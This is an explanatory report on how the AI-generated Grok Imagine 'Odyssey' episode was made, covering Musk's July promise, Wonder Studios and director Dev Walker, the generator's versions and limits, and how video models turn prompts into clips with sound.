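# How the Grok Imagine Odyssey was made with Wonder Studios and director Dev Walker

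## The July promise and the October release

The Grok Imagine *Odyssey* is an AI-generated video series that adapts Homer's *Odyssey*, the ancient Greek epic about Odysseus's long journey home from the Trojan War. As of early December 2026, it has one seven-minute episode. The episode came out on 23 October 2026 on the social network X, through the account of Grok Imagine, SpaceXAI's image and video generator. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), made the episode with Wonder Studios, a London studio that specialises in AI film, and the director Dev Walker.

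Three months earlier, Musk had promised a full-length film. Most press coverage focused on how far the seven-minute release fell short of that promise, and on whether it was any good. The makers have published very little about how they made it.

### Musk's post of 22 July

On 22 July 2026, Musk wrote on X that "before this year ends" Grok Imagine would make "a full-length movie of The Odyssey", and that the film would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) reproduces the post in full. Along with the post, Musk shared a three-minute AI short by another X user (Variety India, 2026).

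In Musk's sentence, the generator makes the film, and he mentions no director, writer or studio. Tom's Guide pointed out at the time that a feature also needs a screenplay, believable dialogue, voice performances, music, editing and continuity between scenes. Musk had given few technical details about how Grok would handle these, and xAI had never publicly shown a system that could generate a full-length film.

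The promise grew out of a quarrel over Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey*, which opened in July 2026. Nolan had cast Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, as both Helen of Troy and Helen's sister Clytemnestra, and Elliot Page, who is transgender, as the Greek soldier Sinon. Right-wing commentators objected that this departed from Homer's descriptions. Musk joined them in a string of posts, arguing that the production "desecrated Homer", according to Prada (2026) in *The Winning Film of the 'Historically Accurate' Odyssey Contest*. He put some of these objections in explicitly racist terms, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan*. Their opponents replied that the *Odyssey* is a myth, full of gods and monsters, which artists have reinterpreted for centuries. Tom's Guide thought "historically accurate" probably meant faithful to Homer's descriptions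 and to the ancient Greek setting, which concerns casting and costume more than history. The quarrel did no visible harm to the box office of Nolan's film, which had grossed $1.79 billion worldwide by late October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film*.

Before SpaceXAI released an *Odyssey* of its own, X offered its users prizes for versions of the story made with Grok, as Hutchinson (2026) reported on 18 August in *X offers $175K for Grok-generated versions of The Odyssey*. Entrants had to produce three to five minutes of scenes from the poem, with at least a minute of dialogue. TechRadar reported on 17 September, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI contest awards $100k to 'historically accurate' version*, that the filmmaker Nem Perez had won the top prize of $100,000. Perez's film and the October episode are separate works by different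 people, though both are short *Odysseys* made with the same generator and they appeared within about six weeks of each other.

The contest gives a rough idea of what a skilled user could do with the tool that summer. Landymore (2026), in *The Winner of Elon Musk's AI "Odyssey" Contest Will Make You Laugh*, wrote about the winners on 14 September, less than four weeks after Hutchinson's report. This suggests that a skilled user could make a few minutes of film with dialogue in about a month, though nobody had yet shown that a ninety-minute film could be made in that time.

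### Seven minutes on 23 October

The release post began, "Watch Episode 1 of our Odyssey series made with Grok Imagine." It invited readers to comment if they wanted "a full breakdown of how it was done", then credited a "Creative collaboration with @WonderStudiosX and director Dev Walker", followed by Walker's account name, @glumlot_. *Elon Musk's AI-Generated 'Odyssey' Is Here to Save Western Civilization* (Hawking, 2026) reproduced the post in full and quoted a line from Wonder Studios' separate announcement, "Homer didn't have Grok. We do." Musk then shared the episode with his followers, according to *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026).

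The company behind the episode calls itself Wonder Studios, for example in its September press release, *UK-based Wonder Studios Expands in Los Angeles with 90% U.S. Revenue* (2026). The X in @WonderStudiosX is only part of the account name.

In July the project was a film, but the October release was "Episode 1" of a series, and the release post didn't explain the change. The episodes might eventually add up to the promised feature or replace it. A ninety-minute film, which is short for an epic, would take about thirteen episodes of this length, and only ten weeks of the year were left when the first one appeared.

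Homer's poem follows Odysseus home after the war, but the episode shows him getting ready to leave for it, and after seven minutes the voyage home has not started. GeekTyrant's *Elon Musk Challenges Christopher Nolan With an AI-Generated THE ODYSSEY* (2026) describes Odysseus arguing about the coming war and slamming a table, his wife Penelope urging him to do his duty, Greek warriors shouting "vengeance!", a soldier getting seasick, and shots of Odysseus's young son Telemachus learning to fight alternating with shots of Odysseus in battle. A narrator with a British accent speaks over some of this, as bdnews24 noted in *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated 'Odyssey'* (2026), and the characters speak English. Reviewers mostly found the episode dull, though several thought the pictures were a real advance on earlier AI video.

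### Prompts, clips, shots and takes

Grok Imagine is built around a video model, an AI system that produces moving pictures, often with sound, from text, images or other video. Five terms describe most of what a filmmaker does with one.

A *prompt* is the written instruction a person gives the model. The makers have not published the prompt for the moment when Odysseus hits the table, but a prompt for such a moment might describe a bearded man in a torch-lit hall, the fist coming down, the cups jumping, the camera close to his face, and any words he speaks. The model returns a *clip*, the output of one generation, which lasts a few seconds. TechSpot (2026) reported that a clip could last up to ten seconds when xAI launched version 1.0 of Grok Imagine in February 2026. Going by Loupia, the limit was fifteen seconds by the time of the episode.

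A *shot* is a stretch of the finished film between two cuts. It is often only part of a clip. If the fist comes down well but the man's hand goes through a cup two seconds later, the editor can keep the good part and drop the rest, turning a fifteen-second clip into a three-second shot. One clip can also supply two shots, with something else cut between them.

Often no part of the clip is usable, and the filmmaker tries again. The same prompt will usually give a different result because the way the model builds a picture is partly random. Each clip made for the same place in the film is called a *take*, as in ordinary filming, where actors repeat a scene until the director has a version worth keeping. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the usual routine as many rounds of adjusting the prompt, regenerating and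 comparing the results. A person rewrites the prompt and chooses among the takes.

All this works on one shot at a time, but a story needs many. From a text description alone, the model may well generate a different face for the bearded man in the next clip, because countless faces fit the same words. The common remedy is a *reference image*, a picture the filmmaker gives the model along with the prompt to fix how a person, object or place should look. If the same portrait of Odysseus accompanies every prompt in which he appears, the clips are more likely to show recognisably the same man. Filmmakers call this *consistency*, and it applies just as much to voices, costumes and rooms.

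If no clip could run longer than fifteen seconds, the seven-minute episode needed a minimum of about 28 clips, and that assumes the makers used every second of each one. The real number of generations was probably in the hundreds, because shots in a film with dialogue and battles tend to last only a few seconds and each may have needed several takes. This second number is a guess, and the makers have given no figure to check it against.

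Counting the cuts in the finished film would not settle the matter either, because a cut may separate two pieces of the same clip. One viewer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, complained that the episode's hard cuts made it more obvious where different prompts were used. A hard cut is an immediate change from one shot to the next with no visual effect between them, and nearly all films use mostly hard cuts, including those shot with cameras. The viewer more likely noticed a mismatch across the cut, say in light, in a face or in the pace of movement. Such a mismatch, unlike a cut alone, suggests that the shots were generated separately.

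### What the makers have disclosed

The makers have said little about the production. They have said that the episode is the first of a series, that they made it with Grok Imagine, that Walker directed it, and that Wonder Studios collaborated. They have not said how many episodes will follow, and they have published no crew list, budget or schedule. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing for *Fortune* magazine, asked SpaceXAI and Wonder Studios for comment, but neither responded.

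"Made with Grok Imagine" is a weaker claim than "made only with Grok Imagine". The episode could still contain music from another program, a human narrator, or stills from a different image generator that Grok Imagine then animated. None of these is known to be the case, but the posts don't rule them out. The headline of Loupia's article calls the work 100% AI-generated, but that percentage does not come from the release post.

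"Creative collaboration" is just as vague. It might mean that SpaceXAI commissioned and paid for the episode, or that the studio proposed it and got free use of the generator in return. According to Loupia, Walker and Wonder Studios edited the generated footage together, but the release post doesn't specify who wrote the script, entered the prompts or did the editing. The post is also an advertisement. SpaceXAI sells subscriptions to Grok, and Wonder Studios sells its skill with tools of this kind, so both gain if the work looks easy and the result looks like the generator's doing.

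The makers say Walker directed the episode, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Any viewer can check that it has English dialogue and hard cuts. The rest is inferred from the known limits of Grok Imagine and from comparable AI films whose makers did explain their methods. The Odyssey episode was almost certainly assembled from dozens of clips, because the generator could not produce seven minutes in one piece. Reference images were probably used too, since the same characters recur from scene to scene and text prompts alone are poor at keeping a face consistent. It is much less certain how many people worked on the episode or for how long.

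The promised breakdown would answer most of this, but it was offered only if readers asked for it. As of 6 December 2026, there were no news reports of a breakdown, a second episode or a change to Musk's plan. In late October, GeekTyrant found no confirmed schedule for further episodes and considered it unclear whether the full-length film would ever appear. The latest substantial coverage, a TechRadar article of 2 November, still had only the first seven minutes to discuss. Musk's deadline is 31 December. A breakdown could have been posted as a thread on X without any journalist writing about it, so the lack of coverage is weaker evidence against a breakdown than against a second episode, which the press would hardly have missed.

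## Wonder Studios and Dev Walker

Justin Hackney and Xavier Collins launched Wonder Studios in London in April 2025, eighteen months before the episode came out. Hackney, the chief creative officer, is a BAFTA-winning filmmaker and a former creative director of the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs. Collins, the chief executive, held executive jobs at the food delivery company Deliveroo and the car-sharing company Turo, according to the broadcasting trade publication IBC. Sifted's *ElevenLabs, OpenAI and DeepMind angels back startup that makes films with AI* (2025) also includes in his background Lumiere Ventures, a London investment firm that buys rights to action films.

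### A studio that also works for hire

At its launch, Wonder mostly made films for producers and advertisers, charging them a service fee, according to Sifted. Short films of five to seven minutes were one of its standard products, so the *Odyssey* episode is a familiar length for the studio. Eight "creative producers" generated the footage with publicly available tools such as Midjourney and Runway. Wonder also used voiceover actors in what it called "pure AI films", so the *Odyssey*'s narrator could be human, but nobody has said where the voice came from.

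The studio has raised about $15 million. It received $3 million in April 2025 and another $12 million later that year, in a round led by the venture capital firm Atomico. Several investors come from companies that sell the kind of tools Wonder uses. IBC lists Adobe's venture arm and the chief executives of ElevenLabs and Freepik, an image company. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the studio's website mentions investors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind without naming them. Sifted had already named Laura Modiano, head of startups at OpenAI, and Ammaar Reshi, a design lead at Google DeepMind. None of these reports lists SpaceXAI as an investor, though they do list people from two of its main competitors.

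*Investment Notes* (2025), from Blackbird, another of the studio's backers, divides the business into three parts. Wonder takes commissions from brands, broadcasters and musicians, develops new work with the owners of existing characters or stories, and makes originals that it owns. Commissions funded the business in 2025. Clients included the BBC and Sky, and the best-known job was a music video for Lewis Capaldi's song "Something in the Heavens", which Wonder made with Google DeepMind, YouTube and Universal Music Group. Mugglehead's *Wonder Studios raises US$12M in seed for AI film production* (2025) put revenue at more than $1 million a year and reported that the studio was also working on an animated feature, *Critterz*, and a documentary with Campfire Studios.

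Maginative's *Wonder Studios Raises $12M to Build AI Production Company* was less enthusiastic, and placed the company somewhere between an agency and a studio. An agency makes what a client asks for and hands it over, while a studio chooses its own films and keeps the rights. The main difficulty with the *Odyssey* credit is that the same people using the same software can do either, so you can't tell from the look of the finished film which arrangement produced it.

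The customers have also changed. Most were British in April 2025. In September 2026, the company's press release, *UK-based Wonder Studios Expands in Los Angeles*, put the American share of revenue at 90%. An American technology company would have been a typical client by then.

Wonder's stated ambition has shifted too. In April 2025, Collins told Sifted that Wonder aimed to build an internal studio, "Pixar 2.0". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the trade publication *Deadline* reported in May 2026 that the studio wanted to become the A24 of AI production. Pixar develops its own software and makes its films with its own staff, whereas A24, the company behind *Moonlight*, built its reputation largely by backing outside directors with a strong personal style. The September press release reported a hire from A24 and described a model in which Wonder shares ownership of films with the people who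 make them.

Like Pixar, Wonder still develops some of its own software. It bought Playbook, a software start-up, and Collins discussed the purchase on the Denoised podcast episode *How Wonder Studio Turns Filmmakers Into Tech Founders*. It is also building StoryEngine, a program that puts text, image and video generation on one screen. Blackbird presents StoryEngine as the answer to the "100-tab problem", in which a filmmaker works across dozens of separate AI tools in a web browser. Walker and the studio may have used it to plan the *Odyssey*, but neither has said so.

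### *Beyond the Loop*

The best-documented example of how Wonder works with outside filmmakers is *Beyond the Loop*, an anthology of four short films that began on YouTube in the summer of 2025. Each film runs about ten minutes, close to the length of the *Odyssey* episode. World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout* lists them: *Memory Maker*, by Nik Kleverov and the company Native Foreign; *Ikona*, by Jovardi; *The Hill*, by Ethereal Moon; and *The Drift*, by Noah Miller. *Memory Maker* is about an artist who makes memories for androids to implant so they can feel what it is like to be alive.

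The studio acted mainly as a producer. In a newsletter post, Wonder Studios' *Beyond the Loop*, Hackney and Collins wrote that they had picked the four creators from Realdreams, a community of AI filmmakers that Hackney founded. They also wrote that the creators and the studio had produced the films together. Wonder brought in four technology companies as executive producers. Executive producers often supply money or connections, but on these films each company supplied its own technology. World Screen did not report whether any of them also contributed money.

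Freepik provided tools for making still images, with licences for commercial use. AI filmmakers use stills as reference images and often as the first frame of a clip. Kling AI provided the video model, for which the *Odyssey* uses Grok Imagine. ElevenLabs generated voices. A filmmaker types a line and chooses a voice, and the program produces a recording in any of several languages.

The fourth company, fal, runs other companies' models on its own computers and rents out access to them. It offered the anthology's filmmakers more than 300 models, along with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to reproduce a particular face or style. An image or video model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and retraining all of them takes a lot of computation. LoRA leaves an original table *W* unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner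 tables *B* and *A*, so the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction needs about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A few dozen pictures of one character can be enough to train the correction, after which the model draws that character much more reliably.

World Screen doesn't break down any single film by tool. The usual order would be to design a character in Freepik, train a LoRA on the chosen pictures, make a still for each shot, animate the stills in Kling, add voices from ElevenLabs and then edit. A filmmaker could skip or repeat any of these steps.

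Walker and Wonder could have trained a LoRA on Grok Imagine for the *Odyssey* only with SpaceXAI's help. Training one requires access to the model's weights, either directly or through the company that runs it, and SpaceXAI controls access to Grok Imagine's. SpaceXAI was a partner, so it may well have helped. Without that help, the filmmakers would have depended more on reference images.

The technology companies' statements about the anthology were also advertising. Gorkem Yurtseven, fal's chief technology officer, said that the filmmakers could try dozens of creative directions in the time it normally takes to render one shot. His claim is consistent with the routine of generating many takes and choosing among them, but it doesn't show how many takes any of the films needed.

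Better evidence should exist. Wonder promised behind-the-scenes footage with each film, and its founders wrote that they would invest "just as much (if not more)" in showing how the creators worked. They wanted viewers to see how much craft the films took and to lose some of their fear that AI erodes creativity. Later articles on the anthology by IBC and Mugglehead don't mention any such footage, and neither does *Wonder strikes distribution deal to include AI content* (Considine, 2026). Still, the promise makes the studio's silence about the *Odyssey* a little surprising, especially since people were already arguing about the film.

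The second season, released in 2026, kept the same arrangement, but CapCut, OpenArt and invideo replaced fal, Freepik and Kling as executive producers alongside ElevenLabs. The filmmakers included the musician Jidenna, directing for the first time; Kavan the Kid, whose AI shorts had drawn more than 100 million views; and Hal Watmough, a BAFTA-winning editor who then joined Wonder as head of post-production. Considine reported on 20 October, three days before the *Odyssey* episode, that the season was moving to television streaming services and that the whole anthology had reached 14.8 million views.

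Wonder is not tied to any one generator. It started with Runway and Midjourney, then used Kling for the anthology and partnered with Google DeepMind on the Capaldi video before using Grok Imagine. Wonder's filmmakers also often combined several companies' tools in one film, so there is reason to doubt that they made every picture and sound of the *Odyssey* with Grok Imagine. However, SpaceXAI had good reason to want a film that showed what its product could do on its own.

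### Dev Walker

Much less is publicly known about Walker, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez calls a filmmaker who specialises in AI. Walker did not make any of the four films in the first season of *Beyond the Loop*. Considine does not mention Walker in connection with the second season, but names only some of its filmmakers. There is no public account of how Walker and Wonder came to work together, or of any film that Walker definitely made before the *Odyssey*.

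One other film has press coverage, an AI short called *The Everhalls* that spread widely on social media in early December 2026. *Curta de IA viraliza com visual de sci-fi dos anos 1970* (Pipoca Moderna, 2026) attributes it to Walker, and *The bizarre true story behind that trippy AI film* (Phillipson, 2026) attributes it to Glumlot, Walker's name on X. In the film, orange-robed figures climb out of a giant head to guide a wandering wizard. The wizard, who has a crown full of galaxies floating above his head, gives up his "light" to get home. Pipoca Moderna noted that Walker had recreated even the technical mannerisms of old British science fiction series. The articles date from when the short went viral, so it is unclear whether Walker made it before or after the *Odyssey*.

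Many viewers mocked the *Odyssey* episode, while *The Everhalls* intrigued even people who normally dislike generative AI, according to Phillipson. Some of the difference probably comes from the material. Nobody knows how an orange-robed creature from inside a giant head ought to move, so viewers can take the video model's mistakes for part of the strangeness. *The Everhalls* also imitates old television, which makes a flat or artificial picture look deliberate. Viewers do know how people look when they argue, so mistakes are easier to notice when Odysseus argues with his wife in a hall. The subject of the *Odyssey* was also Musk's idea, whereas *The Everhalls* looks like a personal project. Two films are not much to judge a director by, but they suggest that the episode's weaknesses were not simply Walker's.

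Dev Walker and Wes Walker, a co-founder of Obsidian Studio who also works in AI film, are different people. The principle that AI has fallen short if the audience can detect it, reported in AceShowbiz's *Filmmakers Embrace Human Creativity to Guide AI in Film Production*, is Wes Walker's. The London studio Wonder Studios is also unconnected to Wonder Studio, a program from the company Wonder Dynamics, although the title of the *Denoised* episode about Collins omits the final *s*. Autodesk's *Theater Talk* describes how the program animates and lights 3D characters inside live-action footage.

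### Who did what on the *Odyssey*

The release post settles two jobs, the generator and the direction. Most of the others remain open.

| Job | On record | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| Direction | Dev Walker | Dev Walker |
| Editing | Walker and Wonder Studios, according to Loupia | As reported |
| Script | No one named | Walker or the studio |
| Prompts and choice of takes | No one named | Walker, with studio staff |
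| Voices, music and sound | No one named | The studio, partly with Grok Imagine |
| Commission and payment | No one named | SpaceXAI |
| Final approval | No one named | SpaceXAI |

Even the relation between Walker and the studio is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) interpreted the credit as naming two collaborators, which the wording allows. SpaceXAI might have hired each of them separately, in which case the studio could have had a small part, perhaps just editing and finishing. Wonder might equally have chosen Walker, as it chose the directors of its anthology, and supplied a crew. It would then have run the production.

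The evidence that SpaceXAI commissioned the project is circumstantial. Musk announced the project three months before the studio's name appeared on it, the Grok Imagine account released the episode, and the post called it "our Odyssey series". Commissions were also Wonder's main source of income, at least in 2025. If this was a commission, SpaceXAI probably paid a fee and had final approval of the script and the final cut.

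Alternatively, Wonder may have treated the *Odyssey* as a showcase, like the anthology, with SpaceXAI providing free use of the generator and a very large audience instead of a fee. The phrase "creative collaboration" fits that arrangement slightly better, since companies don't usually describe a supplier that way. Unlike the *Odyssey*, though, the anthology featured its creators' own stories, and Wonder released them on its own channel.

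The *Odyssey* is less likely to be one of Wonder's originals. The studio needed no permission to adapt Homer's poem, which is in the public domain. But three days before the release, Considine set out Wonder's plans for films and series and did not include the *Odyssey*. This is weak evidence, since the studio may have been keeping the project secret for its partner, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

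## How Grok Imagine makes a single shot with sound

The makers have not said which version of Grok Imagine they used for the episode. The release post mentions only "Grok Imagine", and the EconoTimes report on the credits gives no version either. The makers most likely used Video 1.5, which SpaceXAI released in June 2026 and still listed as its main video model three weeks after the episode came out.

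### Versions and limits

On 28 January 2026, SpaceXAI released an application programming interface (API) that lets outside programmers' software send requests to the generator. The company's web pages still use its old name, xAI. Its *Grok Imagine API* (2026) described a model that could generate video from text, animate a still picture or alter an existing video, and that made sound along with the picture. TestingCatalog reported that API clips could last up to fifteen seconds at launch. The ten-second limit that TechSpot gave for version 1.0 applied to people prompting Grok on X.

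| Date in 2026 | Release | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | API | Clips of 1 to 15 seconds with sound, at 480p or 720p |
| February | Version 1.0 on X | Clips of up to 10 seconds, at up to 720p |
| 3 June | Video 1.5 preview | A new model that could only animate stills, at up to 720p |
| 16 June | Video 1.5 | General release, with a faster version in the apps |
| 31 July | Video 1.5 update | Text-only prompts, 1080p, up to seven reference images, reference voices |
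| By 13 November | Video 1.5 as documented | Up to 14 reference images and three voices, stills pinned to chosen moments |

The "p" figures count the lines in the picture, so a 1080p frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high.

According to xAI, the January model ranked first in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, while Google's Veo 3.1 Fast ranked fourth and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro ninth. The ranking compares individual clips, so it doesn't measure whether a model can keep Odysseus's face the same from scene to scene.

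Video 1.5 came out in stages. The preview needed a starting picture, as xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026) explained, and so did the general release, which xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) announced. That announcement included a behind-the-scenes video about an *Odyssey* trailer that a different filmmaker, David Thompson, had made with the new model. SpaceXAI was already using the *Odyssey* to promote its generator five weeks before Musk promised a film. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) then introduced most of the features a maker of dialogue scenes would want, twelve weeks before the episode.

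The case for Video 1.5 rests on dates. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's documentation, recorded on 1 August that the examples now used Video 1.5 instead of the older model. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, last updated on 13 November, still presents Video 1.5 as the main video model, next to a new and cheaper Lite version. Between those dates, Basenor's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, a post on a shop's blog, reported a 5 September release of a "Video 1.5 agent" meant to improve continuity between shots. The blog is a weak source, but the November documentation does list the image model that the post says the agent was built on.

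As a partner, SpaceXAI could also have let Walker and the studio use an unreleased model. Even with the public tools, they might not have made every clip entirely with Video 1.5. According to xAI's technical guide, *Video Generation*, editing or extending an existing clip still required the older model in November. A filmmaker could use that model to remove a modern yacht from the horizon of a good take, but it accepts at most 8.7 seconds of video for editing and returns at most 720p.

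Reference images involved a similar compromise. According to the guide, clips made from text or a single starting still can be 1080p, but clips guided by reference images are limited to 720p. One way around this limit is to combine up to five reference pictures into a single still with SpaceXAI's image generator, then animate that still at 1080p with Video 1.5.

Later episodes may have to rely on much the same tool, because SpaceX's AI group laid off most of the Grok Imagine team, around 60 people, in November, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

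### From prompt to first frame

Nobody has published a prompt from the episode, but one for a shot of a ship could look like this:

> A Greek galley with one square sail crosses a rough grey sea at dawn. Twenty men row in time. The camera follows from low on the left. Oars creak and waves slap the hull. There is no music.

The fullest account of what happens next comes from Ethan He, an engineer who moved from the chip company Nvidia to xAI in mid-2025. Ethan He built the first Grok Imagine video model, version 0.9, with a few colleagues in three months, and later worked on reference images and extending clips. By June 2026 the engineer had left xAI and given a long interview to the technology podcast Latent Space, titled *Why Video Agent models are next*. Asked how the team had built the model, Ethan He replied, "I cannot comment specifically how xAI did", called the process quite standard,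 and illustrated it with Cosmos, the video model the engineer had helped build at Nvidia. The interview is therefore good evidence about video models in general, but it confirms only a few points about Grok Imagine.

In Cosmos and many similar systems, a language model rewrites the prompt before the video model receives it, because the video model was trained on detailed descriptions. A video model learns from videos paired with descriptions, and the titles people give their videos are almost useless for this purpose. A film of a mountain might be called "I'm so happy today". Nvidia therefore had people describe videos in enough detail for a blind listener to picture them. With enough of these descriptions, engineers can train another model to caption the remaining videos.

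A video model trained on exhaustive captions treats a short prompt as a complete description. Ethan He gave the example of "a cat", which may produce a motionless cat on a white background because the prompt includes neither movement nor a setting. The prompt rewriter adds the missing details. In Cosmos, the rewriter was larger than the video model, which had seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and Ethan He recalled that rewriting alone turned an artificial-looking sheep into a beautiful one. Grok Imagine likely works the same way, though this is unconfirmed. If it does, a language model supplied some of the details of the galley's hull and the dawn sky.

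When Video 1.5 gets a prompt without a picture, it first generates a still and then animates it, according to xAI. The user never sees this still separately, so a filmmaker has good reason to make one first and inspect it. An error such as a second mast on the galley is quicker to find in a still than in a finished clip.

The order also reflects how engineers build these models. Training on images takes much less compute than training on videos, so a model can learn what words mean from perhaps a billion captioned pictures and then learn movement from fewer videos. Its training data probably includes many more pictures of Greek galleys than films of them, so it would reproduce the look of the ship better than the way twenty oars enter the water together.

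### From noise to moving pictures

An eight-second clip, the default length, contains 192 frames at 24 frames a second. That frame rate comes from *How to Use Grok Imagine Video Generation to Create Cinematic AI Clips* by Atlas Cloud, a company that resells access to the model. At 720p each frame has 1,280 by 720 pixels, and each pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue. The clip comes to about 531 million numbers, too many for the model to process directly.

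Engineers therefore first train a compressor, usually a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder turns video into a much smaller array of numbers, its decoder turns the array back into video, and the two are trained together to make the result match the original. In a compressor that Ethan He described, each block of eight by eight pixels across four frames becomes one short list of numbers. If the list has 16 entries, the block shrinks from 768 numbers to 16, and the whole clip shrinks to about 11 million. The compressor mostly removes repetition, because one frame of a ship at sea looks much like the next. MP4 files exploit the same repetition, and researchers have tried training models on them directly, but the format is very hard for models to learn from.

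Everything creative happens in the compressed array. The generator starts with an array of random numbers, called noise, and changes it step by step until it resembles the compressed version of a real clip. One widely used way to train a model for this is *flow matching*. Let *x*₁ be the compressed version of a real clip from the training data, and *x*₀ an array of the same size filled with noise. Training mixes them:

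*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

Here *t* is a number between 0 and 1, picked at random for each training example. At *t* = 0 the mixture *x*ₜ is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the clean clip. Getting from one to the other in a straight line means moving in the direction *x*₁ − *x*₀, and the model has to predict that direction from the mixture alone. Training makes this error as small as possible:

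*L*(θ) = E ‖ *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*; θ) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀) ‖²

The model's prediction is *v*, an array the same size as the clip. It depends on the mixture *x*ₜ, on *t*, and on the caption *c*, which another model has turned into numbers. θ is the model's parameters, which training adjusts. The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the difference between the prediction and the true direction at each position, then adding up the squares. E is the average over many clips, draws of noise and values of *t*, and *L* is the resulting error.

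For example, if the noise at one position in the array is −0.4 and the value in the real clip is 1.2, the correct direction is 1.2 − (−0.4) = 1.6. At *t* = 0.25, the mixture there is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0. The model receives this 0, along with the neighbouring values and the caption, and should output 1.6.

When the generator makes a new clip, it has no *x*₁ to aim for. It starts from fresh noise, uses the model to predict a direction, moves a little way in that direction, and repeats. With four steps and perfect predictions, the value in the example would go from −0.4 to 0, 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1.2. Real predictions are far from perfect at the beginning, because pure noise could become almost any clip of a galley and the model's best prediction is an average of all of them. Each step rules out some of those clips. The broad layout, such as the ship's position and heading, tends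 to settle in the first steps, and details such as the spray and the ropes come later. After the last step, the decoder turns the finished array into frames.

*Diffusion*, the older method, also turns noise into a picture. The model usually predicts the noise in the mixture, so the error to reduce is ‖ ε(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*; θ) − *x*₀ ‖², where ε is the predicted noise. The mixing formula usually follows a curve instead of a straight line. Ethan He said diffusion typically takes around 1,000 steps and flow matching around 100.

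Most systems also exaggerate the influence of the prompt, a technique called *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the caption and another with a blank, written ∅, and the generator combines them:

*g* = *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, ∅) + *w* [ *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, ∅) ]

It follows the direction *g*, and *w* sets the strength. At *w* = 1 the blank prediction cancels out and the prompt has its normal influence. A higher *w* pushes the clip towards whatever distinguishes a galley at dawn from videos in general. The results match the prompt better but resemble each other more, and very high values produce garish pictures. This only works if the model was also trained with blank captions, and Ethan He mentioned that training normally includes a small share of videos without text.

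A hundred steps would be slow, so engineers train a second model, the student, to produce similar results in a few steps. The student's task is easier than the first model's because it has to imitate only that model instead of the whole internet. Ethan He recalled versions of Cosmos that ran in four or eight steps. xAI reports that the Fast version of Video 1.5 makes a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the previous model. The company doesn't explain how, but when one of the podcast's hosts remarked on the speed of Grok's image generator, He mentioned this kind of training, called distillation, and the skill of the engineers who run the models.

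SpaceXAI has not said whether Grok Imagine uses flow matching, diffusion or something else. Atlas Cloud, a reseller, says it uses neither, and describes an "autoregressive" model named Aurora that handles text, pictures and sound together. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, as a chatbot builds a sentence. Atlas Cloud may be right, but xAI used almost the same description for an image generator called Aurora in December 2024, and the reseller may have copied it. The podcast's hosts had the opposite impression, at least of the image generator, but the engineer Ethan He declined to comment when they asked him about it.

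### Sound in the same pass

Grok Imagine generates the creak of the oars in the same process as the picture. xAI says that sound effects, background noise and dialogue are "generated in the same pass", and engineer Ethan He confirmed that version 0.9 had already worked this way. He believed it was the first model of its kind in large-scale use, though Google's Veo 3 had been producing clips with sound since May 2025, some months before version 0.9.

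SpaceXAI hasn't described how Grok Imagine generates sound with video. In other models that do this, a second compressor turns the soundtrack into its own array, and the generator removes noise from both arrays together. The sound and picture can influence each other at every step, so the model can time a splash to the moment an oar hits the water and match Penelope's lip movements to her words.

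The alternative is to make a silent clip and add sound afterwards, either with a model that generates audio to match the clip or with actors and recorded effects. Video 1.5 allows this too, since users can switch the sound off. Adding sound separately gives the filmmaker more control. When picture and sound are generated together and a beautiful shot has a badly spoken line, the filmmaker must either regenerate both or find a new reading that fits the lips. The episode's narrator would have been the easiest voice to add separately, if nobody on screen had to mouth the words.

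Ethan He told Latent Space that timing was one of the hard parts. A caption can describe a video well without saying what happens in each second, but a splash half a second late looks wrong. Captioning sound was also hard. Most models that describe videos couldn't process sound, and even those that could were poor at describing the beat and tone of music. Speech is easier because it is close to written text, so a generator like this would probably be better at dialogue than at music.

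Generated music is also a problem for a film because two clips generated separately will normally contain different pieces, so the score would change at every cut. The "No music" in the ship prompt avoids this and lets the editor lay one piece over the whole scene. It is unknown whether the makers did this in the *Odyssey*.

### Why clips stop at fifteen seconds

Grok Imagine's maximum clip length was fifteen seconds in January, and it was the same in xAI's *Video Overview* from 6 May and in November, although the model had changed in the meantime. Other companies' generators have similar limits, for reasons largely unrelated to SpaceXAI.

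One is the computation needed for *attention*, which most current models use to relate the parts of a clip to each other. The model divides the compressed array into small units called tokens, and standard attention compares every token with every other. These comparisons let the model match the sail in the last frame to the sail in the first. In Cosmos, five seconds of video took 50,000 to 60,000 tokens, according to Ethan He. With 55,000 tokens, the model compares about 3 billion pairs in every layer and at every step. A fifteen-second clip has three times as many tokens and therefore nine times as many pairs, about 27 billion.

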